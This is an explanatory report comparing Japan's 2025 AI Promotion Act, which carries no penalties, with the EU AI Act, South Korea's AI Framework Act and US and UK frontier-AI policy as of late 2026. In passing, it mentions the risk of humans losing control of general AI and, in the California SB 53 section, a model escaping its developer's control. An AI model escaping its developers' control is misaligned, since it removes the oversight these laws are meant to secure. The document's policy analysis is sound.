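# Japan's AI Promotion Act compared with the EU AI Act and US AI policy

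## What does Japan's AI Promotion Act require, and why does it carry no penalties?

Japan's AI Promotion Act is a law that promotes the development and use of artificial intelligence. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025 under Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba. Most of it took effect when the government promulgated it on 4 June, and the rest took effect on 1 September. Companies must cooperate with the government's AI measures, but the Act contains no fines, licences or banned uses. Lawyers and policy analysts therefore often compare it with the European Union's AI Act, which sets binding rules for companies and fines those that break them, and with the American and British approaches. In November 2026 a Japanese government panel outlined an amendment that would add duties and penalties for providers of the most capable AI.

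Hard law imposes legally binding duties, usually backed by orders or penalties. Soft law consists of non-binding guidelines and principles that an authority expects people to follow. A basic law is a Japanese type of statute that establishes principles, plans and government bodies and leaves detailed rules to other instruments. It has the form of hard law but may contain little that binds companies. In *Japan's AI Legislation*, the law firm network One Asia Lawyers (2026) classed the Act as a basic law because most of its articles address the state. Agile governance is the Japanese policy idea of setting goals and revising guidance often, with companies and others taking part, instead of fixing detailed rules.

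### What the Act sets up

The Act has 28 articles, and the official English text is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). Article 2 defines AI by function, as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, together with the systems that use it to turn inputs into outputs. The definition has no threshold of computing power and no list of risky uses, so it covers spam filters as well as frontier models (the most capable general models of their time). The principles in Article 3 are mostly about research capacity, industrial competitiveness and national security. The one paragraph on harm lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of improper AI use, and gives them as the reason for transparency.

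The Act's main institution is the AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes every cabinet minister. It coordinates the ministries and drafts the AI Basic Plan, the government's programme for AI. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and a second on 14 July 2026, and it intends to revise the plan every year for now. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) divides the work into using AI, building it, making it trustworthy, and adapting society to it. The plan assigns tasks to ministries and puts no duties on companies. The headquarters can request documents from public bodies and, where it finds a particular need, ask anyone else to cooperate, but it cannot compel a private company to do so.

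### The articles that touch companies

Only Article 7 puts a duty on ordinary businesses. It covers anyone who develops or provides AI products and services or uses AI in business, so it includes a firm whose staff draft letters with a chatbot. Companies "are to endeavour" to use AI actively, which is only encouragement, but they "must cooperate" with the AI measures of national and local government, which is a legal duty. One Asia Lawyers warned that readers easily overlook this difference. The Act has no clause on its reach abroad, but the responsible minister told the lower house in April 2025 that it applies to overseas companies doing business with people and firms in Japan.

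A company that refuses to cooperate, whether by leaving questions unanswered or declining advice, commits no offence and faces no fine. It may instead come to the government's attention under Article 16, which directs the government to gather information on AI at home and abroad, analyse cases in which improper AI use has harmed people's rights and interests, and work out countermeasures. Based on these findings, the government gives companies guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures". The Act makes these duties mandatory for the government, which "is to" carry them out, but none of its 28 articles lets officials enter an office, demand a document or take a product off the market.

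Lawyers differ somewhat on how much the "other necessary measures" could amount to. While the bill was under discussion, press reports suggested that the government might publish the names of companies in some cases, and One Asia Lawyers treated that as a real threat to reputation. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) noted that the government's later guideline does not mention naming, but still described the undefined phrase as a broad enforcement power that companies may wish to avoid triggering. That seems to stretch the text. The phrase closes a list of guidance, advice and information, and no article attaches an order or a sanction to it, so publicity is probably about the most it allows. A lower-house committee also favored restraint when it approved the bill, asking the government to protect trade secrets and avoid heavy demands for disclosure.

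Article 13 requires the state to issue guidelines that follow international norms. A company that ignores them breaks no binding standard. It arguably breaches the Article 7 duty to cooperate with government measures, but that duty carries no sanction. Ignoring the guidelines is more likely to have consequences for directors under company law. Clifford Chance expects that, after an AI incident, having followed the guidelines would count in directors' favour if someone questioned whether they had met their duties to the company.

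The last provision that matters to companies is the review clause, Article 2 of the supplementary provisions. The government must review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and act on the results if it finds a need. The clause sets no date and imposes no duties on companies, but it serves as a warning to them because widespread refusal to cooperate would be an argument for binding rules. The lower-house committee wanted the government to consider risk-based regulation, in which duties grow with the harm that a use or a model could cause, if new risks appear that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle. The plan of July 2026 went further and committed the government to reviewing the Act "proactively and continuously".

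### What the guidelines and older laws add

The Act sets no standard for safe AI, so companies have to read the guidelines to learn what the government expects. The main one under Article 13 is the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization*, adopted on 19 December 2025. It deliberately gives no single definition of "appropriateness". Under the guideline, everyone who develops or uses AI should weigh ten considerations, including safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and innovation, and decide what suits their own role and risks. The guideline describes agile governance as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting that organisations repeat as the technology changes.

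For companies there are five more concrete requests:

- manage AI risks over the whole life of a system, with senior management involved;
- explain, within reasonable limits, where training data and outputs come from, and tell users what the system cannot do;
- assess the risk of criminal misuse, and reduce false, biased or otherwise harmful output;
- prepare a continuity plan for system failures;
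- keep talking to the owners of the data, and consider ways of sharing the benefits with them.

Some of this is demanding for a company that takes it seriously. A developer asked to disclose training data should answer as far as it can, and even when trade secrets are at stake, it should first consider and discuss the request sincerely. Other parts are loosely worded, such as the provision that companies should develop watermarks and other ways of identifying AI output but need to build them into products only "as necessary".

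The headquarters produced the guideline quickly. The public could comment on the draft from 5 to 11 December, according to the Cabinet Office's call for opinions (2025), and the headquarters adopted the guideline eight days later. In its *Opinion on the Draft Guideline*, the Japan Association of New Economy (2025), a business federation, supported the voluntary approach but objected that a week was too short to gather industry's views, and asked for about a month. The complaint is fair, because a system that relies on companies to act voluntarily needs them to have had a say. The government then spread the text through trade bodies. In March 2026, for instance, the health ministry (2026) sent the Japan Hospital Association a *Request to Publicise the Guideline* among its members.

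The AI Guidelines for Business give more practical detail. The communications and economy ministries first published them in April 2024, before the Act existed. They sort companies into developers, providers and business users, and include checklists and worked examples. *Latest Trends in AI Governance Measures*, by economy ministry official Nagano (2025), describes them as a "living document" with a new version about once or twice a year. Version 1.2 came out on 31 March 2026. Its main addition, according to a newsletter from the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), concerns AI agents, which act on their own towards a goal, and "physical AI" such as autonomous robots. Under the guidelines, companies should build human judgement into such systems and give them only the access rights they need. Companies should also sort their AI uses into high, medium and low risk, and the appendix refers them to the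 EU's list of high-risk systems as an aid.

Agile governance is meant to allow this kind of revision, and adding guidance on agents two years after the first edition is quick compared with legislation. Vague wording is harder to fix. An economy ministry panel discussed the draft on 5 March, and the ministry's *Summary of the Ninth AI Guidelines for Business Review Meeting* (2026) records one comment that the security passage went no further than "reasonable" measures for the current state of technology. The speaker wanted concrete steps, such as sandboxing (running a system in isolation).

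Older laws still bind AI companies and carry their own penalties and liabilities. Two expert panels, the AI Strategy Council and the AI Institutional Study Group, describe these laws most fully in their *Interim Report* (2025), which the government used as the basis for the bill. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information applies when a developer trains a model on personal data without consent, and the Copyright Act applies when someone generates images that resemble a particular manga character. The Penal Code covers fraud, defamation and writing computer viruses, and the report cites actual cases of each involving AI. Product liability and vehicle safety laws apply when a self-driving car malfunctions.

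The panels also listed few or no existing laws for some risks. For a person who becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI and takes their own life, they listed only the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention. For humans losing control of artificial general intelligence, a system able to do a wide range of tasks at a human level, the entry under existing laws was "none". Existing law was strongest where AI is used to commit a familiar kind of wrong, and weakest on harms specific to very capable general systems.

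### Why the government left penalties out

Work on the Act began under Ishiba's predecessor, Fumio Kishida, who opened the study group's first meeting on 2 August 2024, as Jiji Press (2024) reported in *First Meeting on AI Regulation*. On 26 December 2024 the panels approved their draft report and, according to the minutes of their joint meeting (2024), Ishiba told his ministers to prepare legislation for early submission to the Diet. He also announced a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process (a framework for advanced AI that the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023), and investigations of malicious cases, but no penalties. All three measures are recognisable in the finished Act.

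The government's first reason was that Japan used too little AI, and its second was that the public did not trust AI. The table's figures on use come from the communications ministry's 2024 white paper, and its figures on attitudes come from a 2023 KPMG survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries. The panels cited both sets of figures, and the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the AI Bill* listed them by country.

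| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies that use it in their work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

Private investment in AI was also low. Japan ranked twelfth in 2023 with about $0.7 billion, against $67.2 billion in the United States, according to the Stanford figures that the Cabinet Office used. The government argued that people who feel safer will use more AI, so some oversight would help adoption. That is a plausible argument for a law, but the surveys do not clearly support one without penalties. In another poll that the panels cited, 66% of 4,000 people in Japan wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against AI misuse and crime, which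 was the most common request.

The panels accepted that penalties make rules more effective by letting the authorities use compulsion. But such rules can hold back the field they govern, and they take time to draft because rules that restrict people's rights need a clear scope. Guidelines can change as fast as the technology, though they depend on goodwill. The panels added that Japanese companies, generally regarded as careful about compliance, might respond to a new regulation by shelving research and products that it did not forbid. They concluded that the state should respect companies' own initiative and regulate by law only what voluntary effort cannot be expected to handle.

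The compliance argument for soft law is weaker than it looks because it applies only to Japanese companies. If they are that careful, they will probably follow guidelines too, but the panels themselves observed that foreign companies provide much of the generative AI used in Japan.

The panels still saw a need for a law because the government cannot find out what AI companies are doing, or investigate a serious incident, without information from the companies, and it needed a legal basis for requesting that information from both domestic and foreign firms. They also thought that a statutory duty has some disciplining effect even without a penalty.

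At the December meeting, one member asked for strict legal regulation of AI-enabled consumer fraud, while another wanted binding rules only after officials had identified gaps industry by industry. After the Act passed, a member of the AI Strategy Council defended the lack of penalties, according to the minutes of its fourteenth meeting (2025). The member argued that authorities with heavy powers often hesitate to use them when the law is unclear, whereas officials who cannot impose penalties can raise a problem early and look into it without frightening anyone. This may well be true, but the lack of penalties gives a company with something to hide no reason to answer officials' questions.

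The panels still wanted the government to consider whether binding rules were necessary, in proportion to the danger, where AI causes or is likely to cause serious harm to life, property or national security. They were unsure which systems such rules should cover. Other countries were using the amount of computation in training or the number of users to decide, but the panels doubted that size was the right test because smaller models were also becoming highly capable.

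## How does the Act differ from the EU's and South Korea's AI laws?

The EU and South Korea put duties on AI companies, whereas Japan's Act mostly puts them on the state. The EU and South Korean laws both take a risk-based approach and use training compute to identify the largest models, but they differ greatly, especially in the size of their fines. Neither law is in full operation. The EU has postponed its main duties to 2027 and 2028, and South Korea has suspended its fines until at least January 2027.

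### How the EU AI Act works

The European Commission's overview *AI Act* sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Most AI is at the low-risk end of the scale, where the law imposes few or no duties.

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These are either safety components in products that the EU already regulates, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery, or systems for uses that the law lists, such as scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and sorting job applications. Before selling such a system, the provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, document the design, and make sure that people can oversee the system in use.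 It must then show that the system conforms to the rules. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have lighter duties.

Transparency duties apply more widely. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of AI that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated.

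A separate set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, which other firms build into their own products. Every provider must document its model for those firms. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities as posing systemic risk, which partly answers the Japanese panels' objection that size is a poor test.

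There are three levels of fines, each a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

- up to €35 million or 7% for a banned practice;
- up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those by model providers;
- up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false or misleading information.

For small and medium-sized firms the lower of the two figures is the cap.

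### What applies in Europe in December 2026

The EU amended the law in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* takes the changes into account:

- **2 February 2025:** the first eight bans began to apply.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties for general-purpose models began.
- **2 August 2026:** the transparency duties began, and the authorities gained the power to enforce the rules already in force.
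- **2 December 2026:** a ninth ban began, on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material. A four-month extension also ended for generators already on the market, which must now mark their output.
- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk duties will begin for the listed uses, 16 months later than planned.
- **2 August 2028:** they will begin for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned.

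The EU postponed the high-risk duties mainly because it had not prepared for them. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the law, so most companies were waiting for the standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the rest are still in development. Several member states had also yet to appoint supervisors for certain AI systems, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a data policy think tank. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national enforcement cannot start in those countries in practice until they do.

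The amendment also softened some duties. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The amendment moved machinery from the main high-risk regime to machinery's own safety law, which the Commission must extend to cover AI by August 2028. Firms somewhat above the medium-sized limit now also get the lower cap on fines, except for banned practices.

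Other changes went in the opposite direction, giving the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within very large online platforms. The Office can enter and seal business premises, copy records and question staff. A company that refuses to comply can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

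Lawyers disagree about how much the amendment changed, though Raposo (2026) and the National Law Review both imply that the high-risk duties will arrive largely intact. Raposo, who thinks the law is too demanding on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says the EU only gained time. The National Law Review warned companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. However, the EU has already moved the date once, and it will face the same problem again if most of the standards are still missing in late 2027.

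### How South Korea's law works

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Framework Act (often called the AI Basic Act) in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It bans no practices. Its duties cover high-impact AI, generative AI and frontier models, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*.

High-impact AI is AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and that operates in one of ten areas named in the law. These include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear plants, transport, school assessment, and decisions such as hiring and lending. The lawyer Lee Geun-woo explains the test in *The Unfamiliar Name "High-Impact AI"* (2026). A company first checks whether its system operates in a named area, then weighs how serious the effects could be and how far a person really takes part in the decision.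 It must do this before offering the system and can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. If the system qualifies, the company needs a risk management plan, a way of explaining the main criteria behind results, measures to protect users, and a named contact for the person in charge.

South Korea requires providers of generative AI to tell users that they are dealing with AI and to label what it produces. A separate article on safety covers the largest models. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. That is ten times the EU's figure, so a model can count as a systemic risk under the EU Act but fall outside South Korea's equivalent rules. One system may have to meet both the large-model and the high-impact rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

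Larger foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative. Breaches that carry a fine include failing to do so, refusing an inspection and disobeying a corrective order, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. For high-impact AI, the penalty is mostly indirect, because the ministry can fine a company for ignoring an order to fix a problem but does not fine it for the unsafe conduct itself.

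The government has put even these fines on hold, promising a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines (Yoo, 2026), which runs until at least 22 January 2027. Until then, the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents as seeking an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". That is probably right about enforcement, but Lee reminds companies that their duties under the law remain in force.

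Many companies are unsure what those duties are. *Gaps in Interpretation across the AI Framework Act* (Cho, 2026) reports that the government's support desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency. The ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and hopes to publish them in January 2027, or by the middle of the year at the latest, according to *Criteria for High-Impact AI to Become Concrete Next Year* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026). If the revision takes until mid-2027 and the government does not extend the grace period, fines could become possible before the new criteria are published.

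### The three laws compared

| | Japan | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Promote AI research and use | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights | Promote the AI industry while preventing harm |
| Who has duties | Mainly the state; companies must cooperate | Providers and deployers of AI systems; providers of general-purpose models | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services using it |
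| Risk categories | None | Four levels for systems; a separate category for models with systemic risk | High-impact AI, generative AI and very large models; no bans |
| Reach over foreign firms | Covers firms doing business with people in Japan, according to the minister; no local representative | Covers firms that sell in the EU or whose output people use there; many need a representative in the EU | Covers firms whose activities affect the Korean market or users; larger ones need a local representative |
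| Enforcement | Guidance and advice | National authorities and the AI Office can inspect, order changes and withdraw products | The science ministry can investigate and order corrections, but rarely will during the grace period |
| Maximum penalty | None | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (about $21,000) |

FPF's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* gives the fullest comparison of the three laws. It describes Japan's as aiming to drive growth, the EU's as precautionary and working like product safety law, and South Korea's as falling between the two, with "EU-style" rules for selected uses. FPF concludes that all three share the goal of responsible AI and differ over how to reach it. That seems to conflict with its own account, in which Japan prioritizes growth and the EU prioritizes protecting rights.

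South Korea's law falls between Japan's and the EU's in the duties it imposes, but its penalties are much closer to Japan's. The EU's top fine is more than a thousand times South Korea's, which is $21,000 and would hardly deter a large AI company. The ministry's corrective orders are more likely to deter one, because they can affect the product itself.

FPF also describes the Japanese duty to cooperate as a non-binding duty to make reasonable efforts, which is weaker than the Act's own wording. FPF correctly expected the Act to be a beginning. It said companies might move development to wherever the rules are lightest, but that customers might come to treat compliance with EU law as a mark of quality, which would discourage such moves.

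The law firm Bird & Bird argues in *Japan's New AI Act* that the Japanese and European models differ less than the labels it gives them, "innovation-first" and "risk-first", suggest. The EU also spends heavily on AI research, start-ups and training, and Japan asks companies in its business guidelines to match their precautions to the risk. In the firm's view, Japan's approach gives companies flexibility but leaves some uncertainty, while the EU's detailed rules give them certainty but can go out of date. Its example is ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, while the EU law was still a proposal, and forced legislators to add a category for general-purpose models.

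The comparison of policies is fair, but it treats a recommendation and a legal duty as if they had similar effects. The point about certainty is also weaker now, because Bird & Bird wrote before the EU moved its deadlines. That change came only a few days before the August 2026 date that companies had prepared for. The firm's advice is still sensible. It recommends that companies active in both places build to the EU's requirements and keep their internal processes flexible enough to follow Japan's guidelines as these change.

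### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The firm built the tool on another company's large language model, and an employer uses the ranking to decide whom to interview.

The tool is high-risk under EU law, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. The law exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people, as a ranking tool does. From December 2027 the seller will have to test the tool for bias, document it, design it for human oversight, assess whether it meets the law's requirements and register it in an EU database. The seller will also need a written agreement with the model supplier on the information and technical help the supplier will provide. The employer will have to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it is being used.

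None of these duties applies yet. Under the EU's amendment, a tool put on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same version. Only tools intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, in August 2030, even if their design doesn't change. A private employer could lawfully buy an unassessed ranking tool in 2031. This is unlikely to be common, because AI software changes often and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change. But the exemption gives sellers a reason to launch before the deadline and limit changes afterwards.

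For now, the EU enforces its rules on the model supplier, which is further from the hiring decision than the seller. The supplier has had to document the model for firms like the seller since August 2025, and must also assess systemic risks if training the model took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission has been able to fine the supplier since August 2026, and can restrict or recall the model. The systemic-risk duties address large-scale dangers, so they do little for an applicant whom the tool ranks unfairly.

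South Korea's law names hiring as one of its areas, so whether a hiring tool is high-impact depends on how much it influences the outcome. Lee contrasts software that corrects typing errors in a CV with software that scores applicants and in effect decides who fails. It will not help an employer much to say that a person makes the final decision if staff simply copy the ranking. The seller therefore probably has to treat its tool as high-impact, a duty that has applied since January 2026. The model supplier has safety duties if its model is above the Korean threshold.

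The employer's position is less clear. *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* (Kim, 2026) reported the concerns of another lawyer, Kang Ji-won. The law applies to companies that "provide" AI, so a bank that builds its own tool to judge loan applications might argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. It might then not tell applicants about the AI, which would make it hard for them to challenge the result. An employer that built its own ranking tool could make the same argument. At the same event, Jeong Jun-hwa, of the National Assembly's research service, said that the law does not adequately address how developers and operators share liability when something goes wrong. In this example, an applicant might not know which of three companies to pursue.

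Japan's Act does not require any of the three companies to test, register or disclose anything. A seller that consulted the EU's high-risk list, as the business guidelines suggest, would reach the same classification as in Europe but could decide for itself how to respond. The government could study such tools under Article 16 and give advice. According to Bird & Bird, it has announced research into gender discrimination in AI-run personnel decisions. A rejected applicant would have to rely on older laws, such as the ban on sex discrimination in recruitment, and would need evidence, which the Act does not require the employer to collect.

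### Does Europe regulate while Japan does not?

The contrast is largely wrong for the ranking tool in December 2026. Its seller is unlikely to be fined under an AI law in any of the three places, because the EU's duty has not started, South Korea's fines are on hold, and Japan imposes no duty. The laws differ in what companies must prepare for. A European seller knows roughly what it must be able to prove in a year's time and can lose its market if it fails, while a Japanese seller has no such deadline.

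Japan's older laws still bind AI companies, so the claim that Japan does not regulate AI is also wrong. But Europe has such laws too, including stricter rules on personal data, and the EU AI Act adds further duties that Japan's older laws do not replace.

The contrast holds best for the most capable models, and even there the EU's methods are milder than its fines suggest. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice, and the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool for checking whether they comply. Much of this resembles Japan's approach. The AI Office can also begin by requesting information about an AI system, which the company is free to decline, as it could if Japan's government asked. But the Office can follow that request with a binding decision, an inspection and a daily penalty, and the Commission can take a dangerous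 model off the market. Japan's government has no next step when a company declines. The amendment outlined in November 2026 is meant to give it one for the most capable AI.

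## Is Japan's approach closer to that of the United States or the United Kingdom?

Japan shares the US federal government's aim of speeding up AI, but its methods are closer to Britain's. Like Britain, it also has to deal with powerful models that mostly come from foreign companies. Japan's approach is closer to both countries' than to the EU's, because all three governments depend mainly on AI companies' willingness to cooperate. Japan, the US and Britain all moved towards closer oversight of frontier models in 2026, so descriptions from 2025 are already dated.

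### Federal policy in 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden's order had required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. It required officials to review what their agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim. Because Congress had never passed a general AI law, Trump could make these changes without repealing a statute, and the next president could reverse them just as quickly.

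The administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, treats AI as a contest between nations and favours easing rules that could slow American companies down. But in *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, a comparison of Japanese, American and European policy for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Hiroki Habuka points out that the plan also interferes with what AI systems produce. Under the plan, the government would buy AI that pursues "objective truth" and remove references to diversity and climate change from the risk framework of its standards agency, NIST. The plan's conditions on content applied only to AI that the government buys.

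The federal government also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 to 1 in July 2025. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and said that states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

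A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the campaign depends on the courts and Congress. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

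### Federal policy in December 2026

By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration wanted to examine frontier models before their release. On 5 May it announced that several leading developers had volunteered to give NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models, according to EY. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, attributes the change to the cyberattack risks of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and perhaps to the approaching midterm elections. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the testing programme to the Biden administration, which wanted an equivalent of Europe's safety institutes.

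Trump went further on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He had called off a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier draft. He said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way" of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). Officials had considered a 90-day review of new models, according to Mondaq, but the final order allows up to 30 days.

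Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray (2026) note that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. A developer may ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer may also help choose those partners, who use the model early to protect critical infrastructure. A developer can lawfully decline all of this, and the order rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory licence.

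The June order uses a test of capabilities and contains no compute threshold. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* contrasts this test with the compute thresholds that the federal government used before. Some accounts of American policy still list a federal compute threshold, including *Three Jurisdictions, One Quarter* by the technology consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, which puts it at 10^26 operations. That figure comes from Biden's repealed order and remains in California's law. Testing capabilities meets the Japanese panels' objection to judging models by size, but the new threshold is classified, so developers cannot look it up.

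The evidence for export controls is thin. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Four AI Regulatory Tracks in 35 Days* (2026) reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds, and that Japan's finance ministry asked Washington for an explanation. Such a directive would be binding, unlike the voluntary framework, and could cut off Japanese customers. But the same consultancy misplaced the compute threshold, and its report dates from June, so it is weak evidence of policy in December.

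Lawyers doubt that the testing framework is as voluntary as it looks. Mondaq warns that a developer who stays out could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Conner (2026) goes further in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describing the framework as licensing in practice. The administration had still not published the framework by October, and Conner asked which models it covers and whether participating developers may share their models with other governments. "Licensing" seems too strong a word for a scheme that companies can legally ignore, but the pressure to take part is probably real.

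On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now wants officials to use for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success for self-regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The accord resembles Japan's approach, except that Japan put the duty to cooperate into law.

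"Deregulation" therefore describes federal policy in 2025 better than in 2026. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*, Cameron (2026) saw the June order as a major change. The administration's attitude changed more than the law did. Federal officials now ask frontier developers for much more than they did in 2025, but the order and the accord still require nothing of them.

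### State laws that bind developers

The binding American safety rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

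A large developer must:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and protecting its models from theft, and then follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
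- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish those who report serious dangers.

Smaller developers above the compute threshold have some of these duties, including incident reporting. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. This maximum is nearly 50 times South Korea's, though a large AI company could easily afford it.

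California lets each AI company largely write its own safety commitments, and can penalise a company for breaking them or for misleading the public about catastrophic risk. It does not approve models before release. This approach falls between soft and hard law, and would suit Japan's preference for company initiative. Japan already benefits from it a little, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California and Japanese officials can read what the state makes them publish.

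New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Texas bans AI developed with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully.

### The British approach

Britain has no general AI law. The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and finance. Each was to apply five shared principles in its own field: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. The principles are not binding in themselves, but the regulators can use their existing powers. The financial regulator, for example, can still hold a bank to account if its AI treats customers badly.

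This arrangement works less well for a general model that belongs to no single sector. When Labour took office in July 2024, it promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a general AI bill. The government relies instead on its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, which tests frontier models with their developers' consent.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found this inadequate in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The institute is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when the institute considers a model less safe than the company does. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports or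 halt a release. It recommended new legislation, including a duty on developers to prevent harm. Much of the criticism would apply equally to Japan's Act.

British ministers disagree about how far to go, as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to address AI incident reporting and the risk of losing control of AI systems. Days later it proposed a new clause for the bill that, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their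 systems.

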